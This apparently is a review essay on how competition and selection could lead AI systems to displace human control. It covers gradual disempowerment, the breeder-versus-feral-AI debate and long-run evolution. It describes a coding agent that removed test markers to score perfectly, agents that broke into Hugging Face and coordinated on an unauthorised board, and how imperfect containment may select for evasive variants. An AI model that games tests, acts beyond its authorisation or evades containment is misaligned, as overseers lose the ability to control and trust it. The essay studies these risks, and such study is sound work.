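In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60 per cent of national income and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Companies produce what people want because people earn wages and spend them. If AI takes over the work, most of that money will go elsewhere unless governments redistribute it. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have reason to educate their citizens and give them some say. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Even harmful ideologies have lasted only when enough people were left alive to pass them on. That limit would disappear if AI systems could keep an ideology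 going.

Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company that keeps people in charge may lose its market to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure. Reforms can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, for example, citizens would rely on a government that no longer needed them. All this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making individual systems obedient is not enough to prevent it.

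The argument's main historical comparison is with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tend to respond less to their citizens because they need little tax from them. The comparison is suggestive, but the pattern has exceptions. Norway stayed democratic after it struck oil in 1969, with strong institutions already in place. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote and receive pensions. In both cases, however, the state still relied on human officials, police and workers, and there is no historical example of a state that could manage without the work of nearly all its people.

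*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while hospitals, armies or power stations still needed many people, those people would keep some of their bargaining power.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but have little influence, from a worse one in which they cannot afford necessities. Both count as displacement here because people lose control either way. The team suggests measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue, and developing AI delegates that represent individual people. The team expects limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since a country that accepts them gives up wealth that its rivals will take.

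### Controllers who act for the AI

Estep describes another route to loss of control, which he calls instrumental succession. It starts from an older argument by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom that an AI system with almost any fixed goal would protect itself, improve itself and gather resources, because doing so would help it achieve that goal. Estep observes that companies already do these things for their AI systems by guarding the models against theft and interference, training better versions, and raising money for computers and electricity.

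He expects companies to hand more of this work to the AI, until it makes the decisions people used to make for it. He compares the process to a car with controls for both a human driver and an automatic system. The system learns from everything the driver does and gradually takes over, and eventually the steering wheel has no effect.

Estep cites figures from the AI company Anthropic as evidence. Its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The engineers still involved mostly direct and review the models' work.

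These figures show that Claude has taken over much of the writing, which is different from deciding what to build. Car makers also raise vast sums to build and improve their products, but those products have not gained control of the companies. Instrumental succession therefore depends on whether people also delegate decisions about money, access and training. Review could become a formality if AI systems produced more than anyone could check, as Estep expects. He also asks whether a company would still want to shut down a system that ran essential infrastructure.

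Estep is fairly hopeful and thinks people should merge with AI rather than try to stay separate from it. However, the smaller partner in a merger can survive and still lose control, as mitochondria did.

### Comparative advantage

Economists have a standard reply to the fear that AI will leave people with nothing to do. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. What matters is how much of one product each must give up to make another. The same reasoning applies to a person and an AI system:

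| | Reports written per hour | Lessons taught per hour | Reports given up per lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI system is better at both jobs, but it could write five reports in the time it takes to teach one lesson, while the person could write only half of one. Suppose they trade at two reports per lesson. The person teaches two lessons in an hour and receives four reports, instead of the one they could have written in that time. The AI system spends 2.4 minutes writing the reports instead of six minutes teaching the lessons. Both gain, so AI does not make human work worthless simply by being better at everything.

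The same example shows how AI limits wages. Nobody will pay a person more for an hour of teaching than it costs to buy the six minutes of AI time that would replace it. If an hour of AI time costs $20, the person can earn at most $2 an hour. If the price falls to $1, the limit falls to ten cents. Trade can continue at that wage, but the person cannot live on it.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies could, at the same time, make even food and housing harder to afford by outbidding people for land, energy and raw materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which AI displaces workers until people cannot pay for basic needs.

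Trade may even stop. In the example, the AI system saves at most six minutes for each hour a person works, so it has no reason to deal with people if arranging and checking that hour's work takes more than six minutes. In lecture slides with the same title as his paper, Hendrycks says that the incentive to do business with humans will erode in this way as AI advances.

Something like this happened to horses. They could still pull loads after engines arrived, but their work no longer paid for their feed and stabling. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. People are better placed than horses because they own property and can vote. Someone with land or shares can live without a wage, as long as the state keeps protecting what they own.

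Wages could also hold up if computing power stays scarce, or if people keep preferring human nurses, teachers and athletes. But rising wages in the next few years would not show whether they will hold up in the long run. In a simple projection by Kulveit and colleagues, pay rises during the early stages of automation and collapses shortly before machines can do everything.

### Which routes are blind

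Hendrycks sees little use in distinguishing blind selection, in which nobody foresees or chooses the outcome, from deliberate selection. He counts a company's choice of AI system as natural selection if rivals force the company to pick the most competitive one. By that standard, nearly all commercial AI development is already natural selection.

Under the narrower definition, the company's choice is not blind, though it may still be blind to traits the company selects without noticing, such as a tendency to deceive inspectors. Selection would be blind throughout if AI systems copied themselves with accidental changes and spread without anyone choosing among them. If an AI system deliberately designed its own successors, selection would not be blind, because the designer would foresee the result.

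Gradual disempowerment is unplanned, because nobody chooses the final loss of control, but it is not quite blind, because managers choose the steps that lead there. Managers who replace staff with AI to save money are responding to incentives, which need not involve selection. Selection begins when companies that automate drive out those that don't and others copy the survivors. The theory comes closest to blind selection in its account of culture, where ideas could spread among AI systems because they are easy for those systems to store and repeat.

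Instrumental succession is the least blind, because people choose to hand over each task, even if they never choose to hand over everything. Competition may speed this up, but the process doesn't require a population of variants. It could happen at a single company with a single AI system.

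## Whether AI systems are bred by humans or evolve on their own

A company that copies the AI systems its customers like and drops the rest acts much like a dog breeder. Dogs vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of puppies, so dog breeding meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Yet it has mostly produced animals that do what people tell them. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use this comparison against Hendrycks's argument that competition will favour selfish AI systems. They accept that AI development may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows, because people still decide which systems to copy.

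### Who controls reproduction

Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. Each evolving population has a position in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions include how accurately offspring inherit traits, how smoothly success changes when a trait changes slightly, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Most wild animals score highly on all of them. Other populations are marginal cases. Empires, for example, grow and shrink without having clear offspring, and most computer viruses do not evolve because they copy themselves without any source of variation.

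AI development is far from the typical case in several ways. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so accidental errors supply little variation. Engineers make changes on purpose and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. They also borrow ideas from rival companies, which tangles the lines of descent, whereas an animal inherits its genes from its parents. (Bacteria, which often swap genes, are closer to AI in this respect.)

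Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that intelligent agents direct the process. These agents can direct which variants arise and which reproduce, and the second matters more. Plant breeders have used radiation to cause random mutations in crops, and still got plants they wanted by choosing which mutants to keep.

Biologists, too, most often tell domesticated animals from wild ones by whether humans control their reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. A domesticated population goes feral when it escapes and breeds without human control. AI systems remain domesticated in this sense. OpenAI designed GPT-5 and decided to release it. GPT-4 did not produce it by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

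When breeders control reproduction, the traits they want are the ones that spread. Owners often kill dogs that attack people, or stop them from breeding, so aggression towards humans usually lowers a dog's fitness. But some breeders have wanted aggressive dogs, and armies may want lethal AI systems. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that a domesticated AI system is not necessarily safe.

They also doubt that market competition must make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that seem unsafe. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer as the industry developed. But airline passengers bear the risk of their own choices, whereas the harm from Volkswagen's diesel cars fell mainly on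 other people.

Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has many more uses and engineers understand it less well. But they point out that breeders bred plants and animals successfully for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Breeders also made mistakes, such as producing potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance applies only while humans control how AI systems are bred. If the systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to become selfish and to resist people who tried to switch them off. They think this could happen by accident, or because somebody set up such a contest deliberately.

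### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think this danger is close. In April 2026 they published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the journal *PNAS*. Its abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines the term as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Ray's Tierra fits the ecosystem scenario, although he kept it inside a computer.

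Müller's team expects evolvable AI to become dangerous before it matches human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals despite being far simpler. The release adds that AI could evolve faster than living things, because a system could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design instead of waiting for lucky mutations.

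Both sides agree that breeding differs from feral evolution and that feral evolution would be dangerous, but they disagree about how secure breeders' control is. Boudry set out his objections in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and in a longer essay on his website, then condensed them into a commentary for *PNAS*. The three scientists replied there in July 2026, and Boudry answered them in another essay.

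### Many breeders

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, so that anyone can download, alter and copy the model. Müller's team argues that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", because thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors then decide which versions spread. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a social media platform may select for systems that hold people's attention, and criminals may select for ones that get past security filters.

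Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that breeding is still breeding when many people do it. Countless medieval farmers shaped crops and dogs without any central plan, often without realising it. He thinks a variety of breeders makes it less likely that AI systems will all converge on one selfish type. If criminals breed harmful systems, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does when tobacco companies design cigarettes to be addictive.

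This is a good answer to the claim that selection on open models is already blind, but it does not show that people could stop such selection. Unlike a dog breeder, who can keep a dangerous dog from having puppies, a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall every copy. Having many different breeders also offers limited protection if one dangerous lineage would be enough to cause great harm. Boudry himself expects some systems to go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose.

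### Breeding for intelligence

Farmers have bred animals for milk, wool and meat, none of which helps an animal take charge of its own breeding. AI developers instead select for cognitive ability, which Müller's team thinks may close the cognitive gap that lets humans stay in control.

Boudry answers with the example of chess programs, which engineers have selected for greater ability for decades. The programs now beat every grandmaster but have not become harder to control. Like LeCun and Zador, he denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He thinks such a wish arises only if someone programs it or thousands of generations of blind selection produce it.

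Chess programs support Boudry's point about motives, but they are less relevant to the worry Müller's team raises, which is about what AI systems are able to do. A chess program cannot write software or persuade people, however well it plays. Developers now select for those abilities in general AI systems because customers pay for them. A system with them could do more harm if it acted against its operators, whether because of a selfish drive, a badly chosen goal or a criminal's instructions.

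### Tests and deception

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) argues that even careful breeding can go wrong because people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour. In biological terms, developers select on the phenotype. Behavioural tests can miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

Testing can miss rare failures. If a system's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent only when p is above roughly 3/n. Even after 10,000 clean tests, developers could not rule out a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. A system with that rate would fail about 300 times a day if people used it a million times a day.

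Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, acknowledges this risk but says it is an old one, since until recently all breeders selected on phenotypes. The scale is different with AI, however. A bad-tempered dog can bite only the people near it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) notes that all instances of an AI lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can affect them all at once.

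Deception would make testing harder still. Müller and colleagues say that the ability to deceive, whether evolved or trained, gives a system leverage over people, which it could use to gain further abilities, including reproduction with heritable variation. Boudry replies, much as Estep did about resistance to shutdown, that today's language models only imitate the deceit in human writing. A moth with false eyes on its wings does not understand the trick either, but the genes for the pattern spread because it fools birds. Boudry argues that nothing similar happens to a language model after its release, because its future copies do not depend on how well it deceives anyone.

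Testing before release may favor AI systems whose faults stay hidden. If two versions of a model have the same fault and only one shows it during testing, developers are more likely to keep the other. Boudry and Friederich objected that stories about deceptive AI risk circularity, since a system must already be selfish before it has a reason to hide its selfishness. Selection on test results avoids this circularity because a fault that happens to stay hidden can spread even if the system has no motive to hide it.

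Boudry's better point is that when developers find deceptive behaviour, they retrain the model and select against it. For deception to build up over many generations, developers would have to miss it at every step. How likely that is depends on how much of the behaviour they detect, which neither side has measured.

### Escape and containment

Antibiotics kill most of the bacteria they reach, but any that resist them survive and multiply. Müller's team expects the same of attempts to contain evolving AI, because any imperfect control will favour the variants best at evading it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research therefore calls for centralised, absolute and complete human control over AI reproduction.

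Boudry agrees that feral AI would be hard to wipe out, but imperfect containment can still succeed. If 1,000 escaped copies each make five more, and defenders destroy 90 per cent of the new copies before they can replicate, the next generation has 500 copies, the one after has 250, and the lineage dies out after making about 10,000 copies in total. If one new copy in a million is better at evading the defenders, the chance that one appears before the lineage dies out is about 1 per cent. But if a third of that copy's own copies survive instead of a tenth, each generation of its descendants will be larger than the last. The calculation assumes that variation is accidental. A system that could redesign itself to avoid detection might learn to evade the defenders much sooner.

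Boudry expects a long arms race instead of a catastrophe. He calls computer viruses the closest thing to feral AI and notes that hackers and defenders have fought over them for decades without a truly catastrophic result. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct and predators rarely kill all their prey. He expects docile AI systems to help people hunt the feral ones.

Decades of success against computer viruses are weak evidence about how well people could control programs that evolve. Some viruses alter their own code, but by Boudry and Friederich's own account most have no source of variation, so they do not evolve. The comparison with parasites holds only while AI depends on people for power and hardware.

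Boudry acknowledges one large exception to his rule about predators. Humans helped drive many large animals extinct in the late Pleistocene. He describes this as a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and several large, dumb ones, and says feral AI would instead have to compete with domesticated AI. His argument then depends on the domesticated systems being at least as capable as the feral ones and staying domesticated.

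### Precaution

Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that governments should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since some experts think AI could cause human society to collapse.

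Boudry objects that caution can also cause harm. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, and opposition to genetically modified Golden Rice for blindness caused by a lack of vitamin A. But he takes seriously a narrower rule, defended by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that calls for caution only when risks are catastrophic and irreversible.

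Boudry is right to resist a rule based only on the worst outcome, because it would treat a remote disaster the same as a likely one. But the disagreement makes little difference to the most important proposal, a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves, since both sides support it and it would give up few of the benefits of AI. Precaution matters more for wider measures, such as restrictions on open weights, which would affect many harmless uses.

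The original paper also asked whether the world was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry took this to mean that a dangerous AI lineage was about to emerge, and replied that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years. Müller and colleagues say he misread them. They meant that scientists had known every conceivable route by which a new animal disease could reach humans, and that stricter rules could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts this too, since many epidemiologists had thought influenza was the most likely source of the next pandemic. But his doubt is also a reason for concern, because people can't be confident of preventing feral AI if they can't predict how it would arise.

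### How much copying would have to escape

A simple model can show what the two sides are disagreeing about. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a share q of all copying escapes human choice. In that share, self-serving variants gain a fraction a on their rivals in each round of copying. In the rest, where people choose, they lose a fraction c. Their average gain per round is

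qa − (1 − q)c,

so they spread if

q > c/(a + c).

If a is 0.05 and c is 0.20, the threshold is 0.8, so four fifths of all copying would have to escape human choice before self-serving variants gained ground. This assumes that people recognise every self-serving variant. If they miss some, and those do neither better nor worse than other systems, the average loss shrinks and the threshold falls.

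| Share of self-serving variants that people detect | Average loss where people choose | Share of copying that must escape |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Half | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| One tenth | 0.02 | 0.29 |

The variants that people miss may also do better than other systems, for instance because a system that hides its faults scores higher on tests. If they gain 0.05 under human choice as well, people must detect at least a/(a + c), or one fifth, of all self-serving variants to hold them back. If people detect only a tenth, the variants gain an average of

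0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.025

per round even when no copying escapes at all. Breeders would then be spreading the trait they were trying to remove.

In these terms, Boudry thinks q is close to zero and c is large. Müller's team expects q to rise as more systems copy and deploy themselves, and detection to get worse as systems become more complex.

The model treats q as fixed, although a variant that is good at escaping would raise q by spreading. It also assumes that every lineage passes back and forth between the two settings. If escaped systems copied only among themselves, selection by humans would no longer affect them, and self-serving variants could take over the escaped population even if that population were small. The threshold therefore describes when such variants would spread through AI as a whole, but a much smaller population might already do harm.

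### Systems that rewrite their own code

Müller's team argues that AI research is moving closer to an ecosystem, and its example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write software. It picks one agent as a parent, has a language model write a changed version of that agent's code, and tests the new version on programming problems. Successful versions can become parents. Since the agents write code, a better agent may also be better at improving agents.

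The Darwin Gödel Machine meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, but it is not feral. Boudry points out that people chose the two sets of programming problems that largely determine which agents reproduce, and that no agent reproduces outside the experiment. He compares the Darwin Gödel Machine to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria exposed to antibiotics, and credits the comparison to the chatbot Claude.

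Even so, the breeders' control did not guarantee the results they wanted. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts that one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score on a test for hallucinated tool use, in which an agent claims to have used a tool when it has not. The agent had removed the markers the test used to detect the problem, without fixing the problem. It needed no selfish motive, because the score alone rewarded the change. The researchers noticed, which supports Boudry's view that developers can correct such faults, but the case also shows that selection can favour evasion inside a fully controlled experiment.

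### AI that designs its successors

AI systems now also help to design later AI systems, which fits neither breeding nor blind evolution. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude already writes most of the company's new code. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude models made the ratings behind this figure, so it needs independent confirmation, and people still supervise the work. Humans still control which models Anthropic releases, but they no longer supply all the variation, and they could come to depend on AI for much of the testing too.

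Boudry and Friederich expect that selection would still not be blind if AI systems took over the whole process, since a system far more intelligent than people would be unlikely to leave its own development to chance. Blind selection tends to produce selfish drives, so such drives would be less likely. But people could still be displaced, because machines that chose their own successors would have taken over the breeder's role, whatever standards they used.

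In a draft dated 20 November 2026, the economists Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao estimate how much faster evolution could become if agents directed it. In their model, two actions are available and only one of them succeeds in each generation. Everyone who picks the wrong action leaves no offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose it. If a fraction f choose it instead, the lineage loses

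p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

in growth per generation.

Lo and Zhao then change p from 0.4 to 0.6, so that only one individual in 10,000 has the right behaviour at the start. They count the generations needed to remove 99 per cent of the resulting loss in growth.

| How the population adapts | Average number of generations |
|---|---|
| Natural selection alone | 145 |
| Individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit what they learned | 22 |
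| Individuals also try out one variant of themselves per generation | 6.2 |
| The same, with ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

The exact numbers depend on the settings, such as how quickly individuals learn. The order holds more generally, provided that learning is effective enough.

Speed helps only if the test for choosing variants rewards the right behaviour. Lo and Zhao show that when it doesn't, agents reach the wrong behaviour sooner, and trying more variants makes this worse. Suppose the right value is 0.6 but the test rewards 0.5. The formula then gives a loss of about 0.020 per generation, a quarter of the original 0.081. Trying more variants never removes this loss, even though the test scores keep improving.

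In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the mistake, because individuals with the right behaviour leave more offspring. But with a loss of only 0.020, they would need roughly 460 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. People might not want to wait for this correction anyway, because it works through real failures. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, another paper by the same researchers, models how human responses affect the way AI reproduces and how AI behaviour affects human population growth.

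### Copying and the Hugging Face incident

AI systems have copied themselves in tests, sometimes without authorisation, although Müller and colleagues say that this is not yet a consequence of evolution. Self-copying removes the step that breeders control, but a perfect copy gives selection no new variation to act on. In the essay *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book*, the biologist recalls how Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy tried to persuade him that computers would evolve to succeed humans. He thought this impossible unless computers could replicate without any human help and kept getting better at replicating. He adds that improving oneself is not the same as replicating.

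In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some commenters on Boudry's latest essay took this as evidence that AI systems were already behaving like feral ones. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test scored them.

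These findings show unsanctioned action and coordination on a large scale. To show evolution, investigators would also need to find that agents produced new agents, that the new agents inherited particular changes, and that some changes led to more copies than others. Agents that run on the same model resemble one another because of that shared model, not because one inherited anything from another.

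The messages come closer to heredity. If agents passed on methods, altered them and kept the more useful versions, the methods could have evolved much as human techniques do, even though the agents did not. To find out whether this happened, investigators would have to trace individual methods from one agent to the next and compare how far the different versions spread, since counting messages wouldn't be enough.

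The incident is better evidence about breeder control. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. Breeders cannot select against behaviour they have not yet discovered. If the agents had been able to reproduce with variation, many generations could have passed before the company found out.

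### Measuring whether a system can become a lineage

The terms "breeder" and "ecosystem" do not tell a regulator when one has turned into the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to *PNAS* published eight days after the reply to Boudry, propose that developers assess five properties of an AI system and everything connected to it:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances without a person
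- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
- whether it can produce variation, for example by rewriting or retraining itself
- whether rewards, test scores, market success or evasion favour some versions over others
- whether it can act on the outside world, for instance through a web browser, rented computers or robots

In Continual Harness, an AI agent revises its own instructions, skills and memory while it runs. Such an agent has variation and persistence, but a single agent that revises itself is learning rather than evolving. It would begin to evolve only if it produced several versions that reproduced at different rates.

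Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records, like a breeder's pedigrees, that show where each version's instructions, memory and training came from. They would allow a release only if the system could not obtain computing power or deploy itself without supervision, if developers could revoke any version, and if the system had passed shutdown tests set in advance.

Most of these conditions are prohibitions, and the letter does not specify how much variation or unsupervised copying would be too much. Good lineage records could help supply the numbers by letting investigators estimate what share of copying happened without human approval and whether versions that evaded tests left more successors. The argument between Boudry and Müller's team depends on both. The records would be least complete for escaped copies, since nobody would be recording their lineage.

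## What selection would do to the long-run future

Selection could go on shaping AI systems, or whatever minds come after them, long after people have lost control of how those systems reproduce. The results might not be good, even though evolution has already led from single cells to creatures with language, science and friendships. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) called the assumption that evolution will keep producing good results the Panglossian view. He argued that life's past success may have been luck, since observers can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced observers. Even if it was not luck, the conditions behind it may not last.

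### Why the present may be unusual

People evolved a desire for sex and an affection for children, but no strong desire for descendants as such. Few men donate sperm at every opportunity, as a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would. Birth control now separates sex from reproduction. If technology stopped advancing, selection would eventually favour people who disliked contraception or simply wanted large families. Bostrom cites a 1953 study which found that women among the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control, had nine children on average.

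Average incomes have risen for two centuries because economies grew faster than populations. Pregnancy and childhood limit how fast people can multiply, but software has no such limit. Bostrom considers uploads, minds made by scanning a human brain in detail and running the result on a computer. If a population of uploads doubled every week while the economy doubled every month, in a year the population would grow by a factor of 2⁵², or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, and the economy by a factor of only 4,096. Income per upload would fall until most could barely pay for the computers they ran on, and those that spent money on anything else would become a smaller share of the population.

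Rapid invention may also be protecting people from competition. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi points out that the institutions best suited to one level of technology have little time to spread before the next level arrives. If invention slowed, those institutions could drive out the rest. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from a given area, so they grew more numerous and took the land. Almost nobody would have chosen this outcome, but it didn't depend on anyone choosing it. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition again produces such an outcome.

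### Losing consciousness or losing leisure

In one of two futures Bostrom describes, uploads become more productive but lose what makes them valuable, because they rent skills instead of keeping them. An upload that rarely does sums deletes its arithmetic and pays a specialist module when it needs some. Others hire modules for language, and finally for deciding what to do with their lives. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves cannot match their rivals' prices. In the end the economy may consist of modules and networks of modules, none of them conscious, so nobody would be there to enjoy its wealth and advanced technology. Bostrom thinks a conscious mind on silicon would matter as much as one made of neurons, so he does not object to machines as such.

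In the other future, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. People sing, joke and play because these habits once helped their ancestors, or at least did them little harm. If minds that do endless repetitive work leave more copies of themselves, these habits will disappear.

Wit, music and the like might survive if they advertise a person's qualities, as a peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to grow it. Bostrom doubts that this would save them. Much display serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would provide better evidence of its quality than a poem would. Display can also be worthless in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs on the American Northwest coast competed by destroying their own wealth.

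A world of constant work need not be miserable. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns readers not to assume that an uploaded worker would feel as they would in its place. Assadi suggests that competition might give digital minds more joy in their work or more fear of doing it badly. The outcome would depend on which feeling made workers more productive, and nobody knows that yet.

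The first future is equally uncertain. Bostrom concedes that modules may need to be tailored so closely to one another that minds of roughly human breadth remain the most efficient. Consciousness may also come with the kind of information processing that any capable mind needs, in which case competition could not remove it. Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for ruling out either future.

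Minds that keep their hobbies could be outcompeted without dying out. Suppose their wealth grows by 1 per cent a year while their competitors' grows by 2 per cent, and the two groups start with equal wealth. After 1,000 years of continuous growth, the minds with hobbies are about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as rich as when they started, but have only about 1/22,000 as much wealth as their competitors. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the competitors have used up resources that could have supported better lives. Someone who cares only about existing people and their descendants might call it a success, if the competitors left the minds with hobbies alone.

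### The case for a singleton

Preventing relentlessly competitive minds from ever arising would be hard. Some people alive now would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if they could, and even minds that started out harmless might change as they learned or combined modules in new ways. Bostrom therefore prefers to change what competition rewards. A government could tax minds that outsource their abilities and subsidize those that don't.

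He gives three reasons why a free market might not protect whole minds without such help. Competitors that became powerful enough could rob them or turn the law against them. The whole minds' own values could drift over generations. And if a million people each want such minds to exist in the far future, each has reason to leave the expense to the others.

One country cannot solve the problem alone. Suppose that minds which outsource produce 120 units each, and whole minds produce 100. A country with equal numbers of both could take 10 units from each outsourcer and give 10 to each whole mind, leaving everyone with 110. But a rival country containing only outsourcers would produce 120 per head and could outgrow it. Selection would then act on countries. The first country might even drop its policy in advance to avoid being outgrown.

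Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton is a single decision-making order at the highest level, able to prevent competition that would threaten it. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a powerful AI system or even a shared moral code that enforced itself. Because it would face no outside rival, it could protect what is worth having even if that reduced output.

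Assadi allows that things other than a world government could stop competition from shaping the future. Separate states could agree to hold back, perhaps with the help of better lie detection. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its rivals without fear of conquest. He suggests estimating the chance that all of these fail. To use invented figures, if there were a 50 per cent chance of no world government, a 60 per cent chance that coordination then failed too, and a 70 per cent chance that defenders then had no decisive advantage, the chance of all three would be 21 per cent. If nothing else can stop competition from shaping the future, the chance that it does so is at least 21 per cent.

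Strong defence would address only part of Bostrom's worry. A secure community could keep its own way of life while its competitors took all the unclaimed resources. Whether this outcome is good enough depends on how much weight one gives to lives that never come to exist.

The main danger of a singleton is that, with no rivals and no serious opposition at home, it could protect a tyranny or a moral mistake for a very long time, just as it could protect good values. Bostrom acknowledges that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent, and leaves open which policies make sense now. Assadi warns that attempts to stop competition from eroding values may fail or increase other risks. The case for building a singleton early is therefore weak unless people can keep the power to correct it.

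Distance could make a singleton impossible. In *Nautilus*, the philosopher Émile Torres draws on evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that settling space could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply published in *Futures*, rejects Torres's picture of a war of all against all and warns that such doubts could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. Bostrom suggests that a singleton should wait to send out colonists until it can give them a lasting wish to obey its basic laws and to pass that wish on.

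### Colonists selected for speed

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what might happen if nobody coordinated the settlement of space. In his model, spacecraft called seeds fly to distant stars. Each seed that survives the trip starts a colony, which grows and later launches seeds of its own. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so it belongs to whoever lands first.

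The number of successful new colonies per old one at the very front, where every star is still free, is

G = R/(C × A).

R is the resources a colony has for seeds by the time it launches, C is the resources each seed requires, and A is how many seeds must leave for one to arrive. While G, the average number of new colonies each colony founds, is above 1, colonies can launch a little earlier, with fewer resources, and still multiply while pulling ahead of everyone else. Their descendants become the new front, and this continues until G falls to 1 and the front can go no faster. A colony may then launch an enormous number of seeds, but on average only one of them founds another colony.

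Tough seeds are extremely valuable under these conditions. If only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives the journey, one in a million survives when seeds can penetrate twice as far, and one in a thousand when they can penetrate twice as far again. Colonists at the front devote all their resources to such advantages. Those who fall behind inherit the same preferences, so they hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilizations. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

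He hoped the model might explain why astronomers see no sign of anyone else. A wave of colonists could have passed long ago and left a few systems like ours untouched, along with vast resources that grow too slowly to interest them. Such a wave should also have left debris and a front visible in the distance. Nobody has found either, so the model still rests only on its assumptions.

Those assumptions are demanding because they require colonists to differ in their values or be able to change them, to act independently, and to have travelled long enough for selection to take effect. Hanson says he did not study coordination among colonies in detail. In a later essay, he says the colonists' character depends on how strongly their ancestors coordinate during a crucial era (Hanson 2008).

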